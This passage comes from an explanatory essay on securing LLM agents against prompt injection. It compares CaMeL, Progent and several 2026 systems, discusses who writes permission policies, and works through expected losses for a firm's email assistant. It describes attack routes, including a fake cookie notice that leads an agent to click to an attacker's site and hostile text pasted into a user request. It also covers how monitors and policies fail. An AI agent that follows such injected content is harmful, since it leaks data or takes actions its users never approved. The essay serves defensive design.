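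An attacker could not add a step to these programs but could influence which branch they took. In one attack, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice got the agent to click through to the attacker's site. The program already contained a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the click was permitted even though it landed on an advertisement. The researchers had left out CaMeL's policies because a click has no fixed meaning for a policy to check. The same click could dismiss a notice or confirm a payment, depending on what is under the pointer.

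### Successors in 2026

*Bounded Agents* (2026) reports a test that treated the model as an untrusted component. The researchers inserted the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's actions, as if the attacker had already fooled the model. Attacks still succeeded in 18 of 609 pairings of a task with an attack, or about 3%, four of them because the policy had left out a dangerous combination of tools. A person can correct such an omission once and know that it stays corrected. In a separate test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the restrictions reduced usefulness by 8.6 percentage points.

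*AGENTCAP* (November 2026) describes a system that gives an agent permissions for one request at a time and checks them outside the model. No attack succeeded with GPT-5.4 on two benchmarks, and the agents' task completion rate under attack was at most 4.18 percentage points below that of unrestricted agents. The system has not yet been tested against an adaptive attacker.

A monitor often has too little information to determine in time whether the user would want an action. *Kairos* (2026) argues that a monitor that can only allow or refuse actions must either block legitimate work or let some attacks through. Its design can also hold an action and decide once more is known. For the email assistant, this could mean keeping a message in the outbox until the task is finished, then checking it against everything the assistant did.

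Results are less encouraging for agents that run terminal commands. *INFUSE* (2026) reports tests of simplified versions of CaMeL and Progent in this setting, using five models on 200 cases each. Neither measurably reduced successful attacks, and the only added defence that did was built into the model. The researchers limit this conclusion to their own adaptations. One reason for the results may be that a terminal command, unlike a call to a send function, often doesn't show plainly what it will affect. *Tether* (2026) identifies this ambiguity as an unsolved problem for earlier monitors and uses a separate component to work out what each command would do. Its formal guarantees cover the policy, so they depend on that component being right.

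According to *Tether*, many agent products in use rely on a second model to review proposed commands, as Claude Code does in auto mode. Designs like CaMeL have so far appeared mostly in research.

### Who writes the policy

Each of these systems needs someone to state what the agent may do. The CaMeL paper says that prompt injection is "not fully solved", partly because users must specify and maintain security policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, admits that he struggles to think such policies through.

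The contact list is an easy policy because it already exists. A policy for an assistant with thirty tools has to cover combinations of them, and it has to change when someone adds a tool. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a system in which rules can depend on which message led to an action and who approved it. This allows precise rules, but someone still has to decide what they should be. A language model can write the policy, as in Progent, which saves labour but puts a learned judgement back into the mechanism. On the AgentDyn tasks, Progent often gave the agent the wrong permissions when there were many tools, and these errors built up until Progent had blocked almost everything useful.

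The labels also have to be right. Most systems label whatever the user types as trusted. If the user copies a paragraph from a hostile web page into the request, the privileged model will treat the attacker's text as the user's own, and the program it writes may carry out the attack with full permission.

### Rules about actions and rules about meaning

Code can check whether a recipient is in the contact list. A rule against giving dangerous advice is harder to enforce. The action is always the same, showing text to a user, so the permitted set S would have to be a set of texts defined by what they mean. Nobody knows how to write a short program that decides whether a text belongs in that set. For example, a sentence saying that two cleaning products produce a toxic gas when mixed is a safety warning to most readers and a recipe to a few. A filter that blocks the product names can keep the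 recipe from those few only by removing the warning for everyone else.

Some rules of this kind can be partly turned into calculations. *ConfGuard* (2026) describes a monitor for agents that help maintain industrial machines. The monitor checks whether the values an agent uses are physically consistent with a calibrated model of the machine, so a false but plausible reading can fail the check even if it came from a trusted source. A firm can also enforce a ban on sending confidential files outside the company if people have already labelled the files. Any learned or human judgement is then made earlier, during labelling, and an attacker's email can't influence it.

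No comparable calculation can determine whether advice is dangerous, a summary is fair or a reply is defamatory. Trained refusals and guard models are still the main safeguards for these judgments. Because they are probabilistic, developers have to decide when they are reliable enough.

### Attempts, success rate and loss

A simple estimate of the risk is

expected loss = number of attempts × success rate × loss per success

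The calculation is easiest to see with two powers the firm might give its email assistant without any check in code. One is to archive messages. If an attacker gets the assistant to archive the wrong one, the user finds it and moves it back, which costs perhaps $5 in time. The other is to send documents to anyone. Suppose the leak of a confidential document costs the firm $50,000 on average, and that the assistant receives 1,000 hostile emails a year. The annual losses would then be:

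| Success rate | Archiving messages | Sending documents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $10 | $100,000 |
| 5% | $250 | $2.5 million |
| 100% | $5,000 | $50 million |

The 0.2% figure is the share of single tries that succeeded against Claude Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. The other figures are invented.

If each power saves the firm $20,000 a year in staff time, letting the assistant archive messages is worthwhile even if every attack succeeds. The firm doesn't need to know the success rate at all. Letting it send documents is worthwhile only if the success rate is below

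20,000 / (1,000 × 50,000) = 0.04%

To show this with 95% confidence, the firm would need to test about 7,500 hostile emails and see none succeed. Even that test would not cover an attacker who searches for a better email, and the prospect of a valuable document gives attackers a reason to search and to send more emails. The three factors are therefore not independent, and multiplying today's averages will tend to underestimate the risk when the potential loss is large.

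The average loss can also be small even when one possible loss is more than the firm could survive. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $50 million has the same expected value as a certain loss of $50,000, but a small firm can absorb only the second.

Reducing the loss from an attack is often easier than lowering its success rate. If the mail software holds each document for an hour before sending it, the user can cancel some leaks, which then cause no more loss than a misplaced message. The benefit depends on how many leaks the user catches. In Anthropic's study of auto mode, people stopped 13.6% of dangerous requests, and at that rate the $100,000 in the table would fall only to $86,400. Users might do better if the software asked them only about unfamiliar recipients. Limiting the assistant to the user's contact list prevents leaks to strangers and leaves only mistakes among people the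 user knows.

The same estimate applies to rules about meaning. A shop's chatbot that can occasionally be talked into a rude reply does little damage, so trained refusals are probably enough there. Instructions for a serious weapon cannot be taken back once a user has them, and a public chatbot faces attempts from millions of people, so even a very low success rate may be too high. Adding guards, investigating suspicious accounts and withholding the most dangerous knowledge from the model can all reduce the risk, but none sets an upper limit on it the way a recipient check does.

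### When to do without the model

David C concludes that a language model may not be a good fit for a system that cannot tolerate the risk that remains after its designers have done what they can.

One can object that all practical security leaves some risk. The recipient check might contain a bug, a thief might take over a contact's account, and an employee doing the assistant's job might be tricked. A firm that accepted no risk would have to stop using email. On this view, a model that resists 99.8% of attacks should be judged like any other control, by whether its benefits exceed its expected losses. Willison takes nearly the opposite position and calls 99% "a failing grade" in application security.

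The calculation suggests that each is right about different actions. For archiving messages, 99% is more than enough. But when the action is sending confidential documents, the objection leaves out how much more the firm can know about a recipient check than about a trained model. Engineers can find and fix bugs in the check one at a time, and they can list the ways a contact's account might be stolen. Nobody can yet set an upper limit on how often a trained model will fail against someone who keeps searching for weaknesses, and the decision depends on that limit when a single failure is very damaging and irreversible.

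David C tells organisations to manage the residual risk, and advises against using the model only where they can't accept that risk. An assistant that reads strangers' emails and pays invoices could become acceptable if code enforces a list of approved payees and a spending limit. There is no equivalent list for an assistant that uses strangers' emails to decide, without review, which patients need urgent care. That decision depends on what the emails mean, so a person should make it.
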